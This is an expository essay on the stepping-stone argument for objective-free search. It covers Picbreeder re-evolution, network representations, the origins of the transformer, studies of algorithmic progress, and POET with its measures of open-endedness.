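Woolley and Stanley tested what would happen if the finished pictures became objectives. They took six Picbreeder images and ran the same algorithm with a program in place of the human user. The program scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, matched the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and ran the search 20 times for each picture, for up to 30,000 generations per run. A run succeeded if the average error fell to about 5.75%.

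| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

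The algorithm is unlikely to explain the failure, because the same algorithm had already produced all six pictures. Woolley and Stanley also argue that a better measure of similarity would not have helped. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a stricter comparison would have given them even lower scores.

The simplest target was a random picture from the first generation, so it had no ancestors that could be discarded for scoring low, yet six of the 20 runs missed it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring and let evolution adjust only the five connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. Part of the difficulty therefore came from searching for the wiring and the strengths together, rather than from lost stepping stones.

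The comparison also favours Picbreeder, because its users needed to find any interesting picture, while the program had to find a particular one. Woolley and Stanley say that a person trying to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail. They answer that the achievement to explain is the steady supply of interesting pictures, rather than any one of them. That is fair, but the argument then gives no assurance that someone who wants a skull, or a cure for a particular disease, will find it by following their interests.

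Later work suggests that objective-based search struggled because of what it discarded. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the task of recreating pictures that users had bred. Quality diversity matched the pictures far better than a plain search for the objective. The target still guided the search, but closeness to it was no longer the only criterion for keeping a candidate.

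A commenter on a LessWrong review of the book makes a related objection about mazes. A\*, a standard route-finding method, solves them efficiently by estimating the remaining distance. It keeps its unfinished routes, so if straight-line distance to the exit leads it into a dead end, it can go back and extend another. A researcher has no such map and can't always return to an earlier position, but the example shows that a search can have an objective without discarding everything that scores badly on it, a distinction the book tends to blur.

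Diversity may not fully explain these results. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that studies of this kind, including the one by Gaier and colleagues, mostly compare diversity methods with a search for a single objective. Few compare them with a search for several objectives at once, which might also preserve useful candidates.

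### The cost of dead ends

The University of York review describes the whole problem as a balance between exploring and improving what one already has, in which too much exploration leaves success entirely to chance. The book says much more about the opposite mistake of exploring too little.

Picbreeder's visitors must have looked at about three million pictures to produce the 9,758 published images that Earle and colleagues worked with, not counting abandoned sessions. This rough estimate is based on 15 pictures per generation and an average session of slightly more than 20 generations. One run of the automated search examined up to 4.5 million pictures. Picbreeder looks about four thousand times as efficient if we count only the 1,110 pictures in the skull's line (74 generations of 15), but we chose that line knowing it had succeeded.

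Picbreeder's three million views are close to the number of automatic pixel comparisons in a single failed run. Picbreeder still comes out ahead, because those views produced thousands of pictures that somebody thought worth publishing, including the skull. But the advantage is much smaller than the skull's family tree suggests, and a person takes far longer to look at a picture than a computer takes to compare pixels. In research, where testing one idea can take months, the effort spent on lines that lead nowhere matters much more.

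### What the users brought with them

Picbreeder had no overall objective, but its users weren't neutral, since people like symmetry and notice faces. Although one could argue that these tendencies supplied a hidden objective, interest isn't an objective in the sense used here because it doesn't measure closeness to a fixed goal. Someone breeding an egg can decide that it has started to look like a teapot and continue with the teapot. But much of the selection still depends on interest, which draws on everything the user already knows about the world.

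In their book, Stanley and Lehman describe interesting ideas as those that open up new possibilities, which makes interest hard to separate from success. Calling a find interesting then means predicting that it will be a stepping stone, and the advice to follow what is interesting is only as reliable as that prediction. Hersh adds that results also need practical or theoretical importance. That seems right, but judging practical importance means asking what a result is for, which reintroduces goals.

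Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of its human users, to test how much the humans mattered. They mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). They ran each set-up six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. In one version they gave the model 1,000 different personalities, such as one fond of the colour of terracotta. They measured how well each collection of pictures covered a list of 1,824 common objects, and how widely the pictures and their captions varied.

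| Who chose the pictures | Coverage of common objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| AI model, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

By default, the model's pictures were barely more varied than random ones. It kept returning to the same few pictures and published dozens of slight variations on them. The personalities helped a lot, and with them the model matched people on captions. But in the runs with many personalities, 10% to 20% of the collection was busy, unreadable patterns, which probably inflated the score. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

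Removing the objective was therefore not enough to produce a varied collection, because the model had the same freedom and controls as the human users but produced a narrower one. The human site also had many users with different tastes, and the effect of the added personalities suggests that this variety helped. The scores are rough, and on one of them random choices score close to the model's, so they probably understate how much better the human pictures look.

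### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can recover the skull that Woolley and Stanley's search failed to reach. It calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections at once. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it on the finished picture. The resulting picture looked identical to the original. A search with a direct objective can therefore reach the skull if it has a better way of adjusting connections and a suitable network, although the same training failed on the original, unlayered wiring.

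Stanley and Lehman, two of the paper's four authors, now make a different argument, about how a network produces a picture rather than whether a search can find one. Each unit in these networks responds to every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and later units build on it. In the trained copy, the two halves become symmetrical only at the output, and the units before it contain irregular patches that look little like a skull.

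Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

A V-shaped line illustrates the difference. Suppose one network computes *k* × |*x*|, and another computes the right arm as *a* × *x* for positive *x* and the left arm as *b* × (−*x*) for negative *x*. When *k*, *a* and *b* all equal 1, both networks draw the same V. Changing *k* to 0.5 halves the slope of both arms, so the V stays symmetric. Changing *a* to 0.5 halves the slope of only the right arm and breaks the symmetry, because the second network doesn't encode the fact that its arms match.

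Kumar and colleagues made the same kind of change to the skull networks, one connection at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some connections opened the mouth or closed one eye, and the picture was still a skull. In the trained copy, changing any connection distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. If these networks were stepping stones, the Picbreeder network would lead to many other faces and the copy to almost none, even though any test of their output would score them equally.

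Some evidence suggests that the difference affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture and then change it back. After 30 rounds of opening and closing the skull's mouth, the Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while copies trained by gradient descent damaged it. The advantage disappeared when the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side. Most of the useful changes came from altering the Picbreeder networks, which favours those networks, but the result also held for two changes designed by an image-editing model.

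### How far the skull generalises

Three pictures are a small sample, and Kumar and colleagues chose them because they were good examples. They cite a broader 2018 survey that found well-organised networks to be common on Picbreeder, so the skull is probably not an exception. They also describe the setting as a toy domain and do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better than ordinary training. Their evidence about large language models is much weaker. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese, whereas GPT-4 got it right.

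That improvement could mean that GPT-4 has a single procedure for addition, or just that it learned more separate cases. Kumar and colleagues accept that they can't tell which from its answers. The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute from behaviour alone, since a badly organised network could still get a perfect score. Examining the network's internals would help, but researchers would need to agree on how to measure good organisation, and in a language model nobody can view each unit's whole behaviour as a picture.

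It is also unclear whether the lack of an objective made the Picbreeder networks tidy, since they started small and grew, and people who like symmetry chose them. Woolley and Stanley's experiment separates some of these causes. Their automated search also started small, but when it aimed at the crescent, its networks had almost four times as many connections as the original. Pursuing the target seems to have encouraged a patchwork of small corrections, even without gradient descent.

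The shape of the network also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained it by gradient descent, which produced partly organised, symmetrical units. They also started with a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, cutting one network from 5,477 connections to 343. The result was better organised than networks cut to the same size by three standard methods. The effect was strongest at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture.

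*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman and Stanley also co-authored, goes further by changing what the network has to optimise. A second, smaller network tries to compress and rebuild the activity of the main network's units. The main network is trained both to draw the picture and to keep its activity regular enough for the second network to rebuild. On the Picbreeder butterfly, this produced visibly more orderly units. On a problem in modular arithmetic, a small network built like a language model learned the general rule in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps.

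Kumar and colleagues had suggested that good organisation might need an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but Sheppard and colleagues conclude that it may not. Their method adds a second objective to gradient descent and doesn't need people to pick out interesting images. The experiments so far cover only small networks and simple tasks, and it is not yet known whether the same training would make a large language model better at producing new ideas.

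## Did the breakthroughs of machine learning come from pursuing goals?

Stanley applies the stepping-stone argument to his own field in O'Reilly's *Effective mechanisms for searching the space of machine learning algorithms*. He argues that machine learning researchers judge new algorithms by fixed criteria, such as provable advantages, so nobody builds on interesting but incomplete work. According to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he considers the drive to improve benchmarks every year dangerous.

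Language models are a good test of this because their main parts have well-documented origins, and several come from work on other problems.

| Part | Date | Original purpose | Role in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | 1970s | Video games and film animation | Do the arithmetic of training |
| Attention | 2014 | Translating long sentences | Lets the model draw on any earlier word |
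| Residual connections | 2015 | Recognising objects in photographs | Make deep networks easier to train |
| Transformer | 2017 | Faster and better translation | Standard network design |

### From translation to language models

In the early 2010s, neural networks for translation encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, then wrote the translation from that list. Long sentences didn't fit well in it. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) let the network look back at the source instead. Before writing each word, the network gives the source words weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the numbers that represent those words. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, which puts the noun first, most of the weight went to "Area" and then moved back to the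 other two words.

On English-to-French translation, attention raised the score of otherwise similar networks from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Bahdanau and colleagues were pursuing a goal, and their idea immediately brought them closer to it. But in recollections gathered by Turing Post, Bahdanau admits he did not foresee that attention could become the core operation of a network.

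That step came three years later. The translation networks of the time were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word after another, so a 50-word sentence took 50 steps that could not run at the same time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped recurrence and relied on attention, so a computer could process all the words of a training sentence at once. The transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two BLEU points after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. Vaswani and colleagues expected it to have other uses, since they also tested it on grammatical analysis and planned to try images, audio and video, but the plans in their conclusion did not include general-purpose language models.

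The next step, from translation to language modeling, was short because the half of the transformer that writes the translation already predicts each word from the words before it, with the source sentence as extra help. Without the source sentence, it is a language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths) to 17 billion, and introduces GPT-3, with 175 billion.

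This history supports the claim that people can't foresee what their discoveries will lead to. It gives little support to the claim about deception. Attention and the transformer both raised the translation score as soon as they appeared, so nobody had to accept a lower score first. Translation is also much closer to language modelling than vacuum tubes are to computing.

### From games to neural networks

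Graphics chips are a better example of an unrelated stepping stone. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a computer can calculate the entries of the result independently. Graphics chips suit this work because they do many simple calculations at once, as drawing a screen full of pixels requires, whereas ordinary processors are built to work through varied instructions in order. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces graphics chips to games and film animation in the 1970s and describes how researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s.

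Researchers argued in the early 1980s that neural networks needed parallel hardware, and several groups built specialised machines over the next two decades. Many of these suited logic programs better than neural networks. Some later neural network chips were promising, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them. Researchers eventually got the parallel hardware they needed from graphics processors, which had been developed for gamers.

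However, the researchers had correctly identified the missing part and failed because they lacked the money to develop it, not because their goal was deceptive. The games industry had millions of customers to pay for better chips every year. Once neural networks became profitable, pursuing the goal directly worked too, and companies such as Google designed chips specifically for them.

### Two contests with fixed targets

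The ImageNet contest, held yearly from 2010 to 2017, is the standard example of a benchmark that drove progress. Entrants received 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and were judged mainly on how often the right label was missing from their program's five best guesses. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015, the winner's error rate was below 4%.

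At the time, most computer vision researchers preferred other methods, and many distrusted neural networks. The common score helped neural networks because nobody could dismiss a lead of eleven percentage points as a matter of taste. The contest also produced stepping stones for other researchers. The 2015 winner used residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and Vaswani and colleagues later used them around each part of every transformer layer.

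Protein structure prediction had an even more specific target. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

Defenders of the stepping-stone view can reply that the necessary discoveries had already been made by then. AlexNet combined graphics chips with two much older ideas, backpropagation (the calculation behind gradient descent) and the convolutional network (which looks for the same small patterns all over an image). AlphaFold 2 used attention, large databases of gene sequences, and roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century, mostly because they wanted to understand those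 particular proteins. CASP had set much the same target for more than twenty years before anyone came close, so having a target was not enough.

This reply is stronger for ImageNet than for AlphaFold. DeepMind's researchers designed new network parts specifically for the problem, including one that pushes the distances between any three amino acids to fit together as a triangle. For ImageNet, convolutional networks were already available in 2012, partly because a small group supported by the Canadian institute CIFAR had kept working on neural networks while other methods did better on benchmarks. If everyone had worked only on the methods with the best scores, AlexNet would have had much less to build on. This is probably the best evidence in the field's history for Stanley's complaint.

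### Predicting the next word

Language model scaling is the hardest case for the stepping-stone view because developers pursued a single objective for years. That objective was to lower the loss, which for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss on the word from 1.39 to 0.69. Developers made models larger, trained them on more text, and kept the changes that lowered the average loss.

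Scaling up language models produced abilities that nobody had trained for separately. GPT-3 could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and across 42 benchmarks, performance with examples improved faster with model size than performance without them. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

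The choice of next-word prediction as an objective fits the stepping-stone view more easily. Engineers had long used it in speech recognition to choose between words that sound alike, and the task doesn't look much like arithmetic or programming. An early sign of its wider value came as a surprise. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a model that was trained only to generate product reviews, yet contained a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

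Finding a good objective was therefore partly a matter of luck and curiosity. But once researchers had it, they kept using it as models grew from 100 million to 175 billion parameters, without reaching a dead end. An objective can evidently stay useful through a very large increase in scale, so how ambitious a goal is, taken alone, is a poor guide to when its score will mislead.

### Ideas that wait for hardware

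Hooker gives a different explanation of why good ideas go unused. A hardware lottery occurs when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it isn't better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation dates from the 1960s, and researchers combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but the field didn't widely accept deep networks until the 2010s. Ordinary processors couldn't move data to and from memory fast enough to train networks with many layers.

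Stanley argues that researchers reject good ideas because they use the wrong measure. Hooker argues that the measure may be fine, but the results depend on the hardware as well as the idea. A deep network that couldn't finish training on a 1995 processor was a bad choice at the time. More tolerance for odd ideas might have kept research on such networks going, as CIFAR's support did, but it wouldn't have made them work. Hooker therefore wants to make it cheaper to try new combinations of hardware, software and algorithms.

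Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. Capsule networks, designed in 2017 to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for large multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that transformers could crowd out alternatives such as text diffusion because chip designers now optimise for transformers. Neither example shows that the neglected idea would have won on other hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

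Researchers can also improve the odds that their ideas succeed. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, partly because this creates demand for it. The transformer's designers took the simpler approach of fitting their idea to the chips they had, which is part of why it succeeded. They chose a form of attention that was much faster in practice because it could use existing, highly optimised code for multiplying matrices.

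### A few large gains or many small ones?

Steady progress should come from many small improvements, and losing any one of them should hardly matter. If progress depends on stepping stones instead, a few discoveries should account for most of the gain. These discoveries should often come from other work, and some should look unpromising at first.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on past models to estimate how much less computation newer methods need to reach the same loss. The estimated progress looks fairly steady. The transformer accounted for only about 20% of the gains over nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, and the pace didn't clearly drop afterwards.

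Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the methods directly and got very different results. They trained small transformers with and without individual improvements, and compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017. Most individual changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. At small scale, the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, together improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

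The gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened with scale. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing budget roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the budgets of 2023:

| Source of the gain since 2012 | Efficiency factor | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
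| Other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The factors multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms. The second row shows the gain from correcting an influential 2020 rule that developers should spend extra computation mostly on larger models. A 2022 study found that model size and data should grow together. That gain came from directly studying how to lower the loss, while the much larger gain came from translation research.

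These results also suggest that a single invention can look like steady progress when budgets rise. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The researchers assume that the advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant two times, so it does not grow.

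The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the projection to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude of computation, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic. Varying the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the small-scale measurements held fixed. Mixture-of-experts may also account for a larger share. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later estimates of 7 and 20 times, instead of 2, with the advantage growing at larger scales.

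The main factor missing from this accounting is better data, which fits the steady model better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the data gains came from collecting more of the web and filtering it more carefully, though not every new dataset helped on their tests. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they measured progress after the biggest jump. The smaller gain from model design is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most later changes were small. Patel and Han also warn that data filtering may matter less for large models.

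The record of network design thus fits the stepping-stone model better than the steady one, because one discovery, the transformer, dominates and came from work on another task. The record fits less well with the model's prediction that important discoveries look unpromising. The transformer was several times as efficient as the LSTM even in very small experiments, so a researcher choosing designs by their loss would have kept it. Forethought argues that rising budgets would have made the transformer hard to miss anyway, since by 2026 even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM.

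Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might instead do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A researcher who tests ideas at small scale and keeps only the best would discard these algorithms, which would be a real case of deception. We can't determine from the published record how often this has happened, because few people write up ideas that failed a small test, and hardly anyone spends a thousand times as much to test them again.

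## Can a program keep inventing new problems, and how would anyone tell?

In most of machine learning, researchers choose a problem and an algorithm looks for a solution. Once it has found one, running it longer gains nothing. Novelty search and quality diversity have a similar limit because the world they search never changes. A robot in a closed maze, for example, eventually runs out of new places to end up. To keep going, a search needs new problems as well as new solutions.

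An earlier program, minimal criterion coevolution, evolved mazes together with the networks that had to solve them. It kept a new maze only if an existing network could already solve it, so it discarded mazes that a network could have learned to solve with some training. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that keeps such problems and trains networks on them.

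### Pairs of courses and walkers

POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a small neural network that steers a simulated two-legged walker along it. The walker gains points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or using a lot of force, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves the course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

A few numbers describe each course, including the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and an untrained walker. It then repeats three steps, training in every round and doing the other two less often:

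1. It makes new courses by copying those whose walkers score at least 200 and changing some of their numbers slightly. It tries the original course's walker on each copy, and discards the copy if the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to copies that differ most from earlier courses, and removes the oldest courses when the list is full.
2. It trains each walker on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifting the connection strengths towards the copies that did well.
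3. It tries each walker on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training. If a walker beats the one already paired with a course, a copy of it takes over that course.

The program still optimizes each walker for its score on its own course, but it has no objective for the collection of courses and no final target course. The third step is goal switching, as in MAP-Elites, except that the goals keep changing.

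### A way of walking that moved between courses

Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019), in *POET*, follow one exchange between a flat course and a copy of it with small stumps.

| Round | Score on the flat course | Score on the course with stumps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 298 | 207 |
| 1,175 | 311 | 304 |
| 2,300 | 349 | – |

By round 400, the walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. POET then created the course with stumps and started it with the same walker, which kept stumbling. Its score of 207 was inside the range for new courses but too low to count as a solution. With more training, the walker learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

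At round 1,175, POET tried the upright walker on the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. Further training there raised the score to 349. When the researchers trained the crouching walker on the same course for 3,000 rounds without transfers, its score reached only 309.

The flat course's walker was a stepping stone to solving the course with stumps, and the new walker was a stepping stone back to a better way of crossing flat ground. The flat course was already solved, so the second transfer improved an existing solution. A teacher would probably not plan this route, because it uses practice on a harder course to improve performance on an easier one.

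A search could easily miss such a find. The upright walker scored 311 when it arrived, barely more than the crouching walker could reach with long training. Most of the upright walker's advantage appeared only after it trained further.

### Trying to reach the same courses directly

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on each of five courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same training method as POET and made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps.

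| Course | Best score in five attempts (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large steps down | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first difficult obstacle. At one gap, a walker lowered a foot to the bottom and balanced there until time ran out. Stopping scores better than a failed jump, which loses 100 points, so the objective discourages the attempts that might eventually get a walker across.

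A fairer comparison uses a curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder. The researchers started walkers on flat ground and moved the obstacles step by step towards those of a chosen POET course. A walker advanced to the next step when it scored 200. The researchers grouped the target courses by how many thresholds each one passed out of three, which covered stump height, gap width and roughness. All three thresholds were above the levels in the standard hard version of the task, and the roughness threshold was 4.5 times as high.

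| Class of course | Thresholds passed | Average rounds POET needed | Hand-made curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 1 | 638 | Often solved |
| Very challenging | 2 | 1,180 | Failed |
| Extremely challenging | 3 | 2,178 | Failed |

Transfers were essential to POET's success. In three further runs without them, it solved no extremely challenging courses. With transfers, about half of all attempts to replace a course's walker succeeded, but this figure is probably inflated. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) suspected that many replacements were due to luck, so they required a new walker to pass a stricter test both before and after a step of training. The success rate fell to 22%, and POET solved equally hard courses with about 80% of the computation it had needed before.

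*Enhanced POET* (Clune and Stanley, 2020) also repeated the main comparison with a second training algorithm and a different curriculum, which raised the whole landscape from flat to full height in 50 small steps. The targets were 15 courses taken from the early, middle and late stages of five POET runs. Direct training solved none of the late courses, and the curriculum did significantly worse on them than POET. The paper points out that one of the algorithms that failed had solved the same courses as part of POET.

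These results are strong evidence that working on many problems at once helps, but both curricula were simple, and a skilled designer might do better. The comparison also gave each curriculum only as much computation as POET had spent on the target course and its ancestors. This leaves out POET's work on other branches, just as counting only the pictures in the skull's line on Picbreeder leaves out all the others. With 20 courses and up to 25,200 rounds, a single POET run could include around 500,000 training steps.

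POET produces many solved courses in one run, so the computation for the whole run matters less to someone who wants many of them. Getting one particular course takes the same full run, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a chosen target.

### Comparing courses by who does well on them

POET needs a measure of how different two courses are so that it can favour new kinds. The 2019 version compared the numbers describing their stumps, gaps and roughness, so it could detect only the differences its designers had listed. Enhanced POET instead compares how the walkers rank on each course.

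Suppose three walkers, A, B and C, are ranked on each course. The best gets 0.5, the middle one 0 and the worst −0.5. Walker C keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps.

| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C | Distance from flat course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gentle slope | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Low steps | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
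| High stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The distance is the straight-line distance between two rows of numbers. For the high stumps, it is the square root of 1² + 0² + 1². The slope looks different from the flat course, but the walkers rank in the same order on both, so the program treats the two as the same problem. Before ranking, the program treats all very low scores as equal to one another, and does the same with very high scores, because differences between outright failures or between easy successes are weak evidence of what a walker could learn.

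This method needs no knowledge of obstacles, and could in principle compare any problems that several agents can attempt. But with the original course generator, it took 82% more computation than the hand-designed measure to reach the same variety and difficulty. It also detects only differences that affect the current walkers, so it treats two courses as identical if every walker fails on both, even if the courses require different skills.

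Comparing courses by rank also allowed Enhanced POET to use a much richer course generator. It generates landscapes with compositional pattern-producing networks, the same kind of network that produced Picbreeder's images. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Early networks produce flat or sloping ground. Later ones have more units and connections, and they produce jagged landscapes that a short list of stumps and gaps could not describe.

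### Counting problems that are new and solved

Researchers had already tried to measure whether a system keeps inventing. Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros describe one such measure, the "activity statistics" that Mark Bedau introduced in 1992, in an article for O'Reilly. An artificial world called Geb passed the hardest version of this test, but people watching it saw little of interest beyond creatures learning to chase each other. The article concludes that judging innovation may be partly subjective.

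Enhanced POET introduced a simpler measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it meets two conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker from the whole run so far, including those no longer in use.
- The system eventually solves it.

The first condition excludes courses that an old walker can already complete easily, and the second excludes impossible ones. The total can never fall, so a continued rise is the sign that the program is still inventing new problems.

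In Enhanced POET, the count rose throughout runs of 60,000 rounds, each of which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. It rose slightly more slowly after round 30,000, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses needing more training. The original POET's count kept pace at first but levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Its generator could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it gradually ran out of new courses.

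This comparison changed the generator, the distance measure and the transfer test together, so it can't separate their effects. The generator is the most likely cause of the longer run, because neither of the other two changes had produced harder courses when the researchers tested each with the old generator.

Wang and colleagues expect Enhanced POET's count to level off too. The generator can produce an unlimited number of landscapes, but a walker with a fixed body can cross only some of them. They describe the algorithm as arguably unbounded and the obstacle courses as finite. Computing power and the size of the walkers' networks also limit the search in practice. The count shows that invention continued for 60,000 rounds, but it doesn't show that invention would never stop.

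### A definition based on prediction

ANNECS applies only to systems that create problems and solve them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness for any process that produces a series of outputs, such as designs, game strategies or papers. In this definition, an observer looks at the outputs in order and tries to predict later ones.

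Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs. The process is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every later *T*, there is some *T*′ after *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

If an observer stops learning, there will always be a later output that is harder to predict, while an observer who keeps learning gets better at predicting any given output. For example, the simple error ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t* meets both conditions.

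| Outputs seen | Error on output 4 | Error on output 5 | Error on output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

Random noise fails the test. Someone watching rolls of a fair die can learn that each number comes up a sixth of the time, but the hundredth roll is no harder to predict than the tenth. Hughes and colleagues give television static as an example. They also consider a television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, which may keep surprising the viewer but isn't learnable because earlier channels give no information about the next one.

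A process that repeats itself fails the definition for a different reason. Once an observer has seen a traffic light go through its full cycle, they can predict the order of all later colours. Their error is zero however far ahead they look, so later colours never become harder to predict. The first cycle may have been surprising, but the definition requires novelty at every point in time.

A research field can pass this test of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues imagine a student reading another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still. Reading the earlier papers makes each later one less surprising. But nobody can confirm that the surprises will continue forever. The strict version of learnability also requires every additional paper to improve the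 student's predictions, so a single misleading result could violate it. Hughes and colleagues therefore also suggest a weaker version, in which reading more papers only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse.

### The verdict depends on who is watching, and for how long

A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse, and already familiar to an alien with far more knowledge. Similarly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from. An observer who knew perfect play, and judged each strategy by how well it did against perfect play, would find nothing new. An average player might be surprised by the strategies but unable to learn from them.

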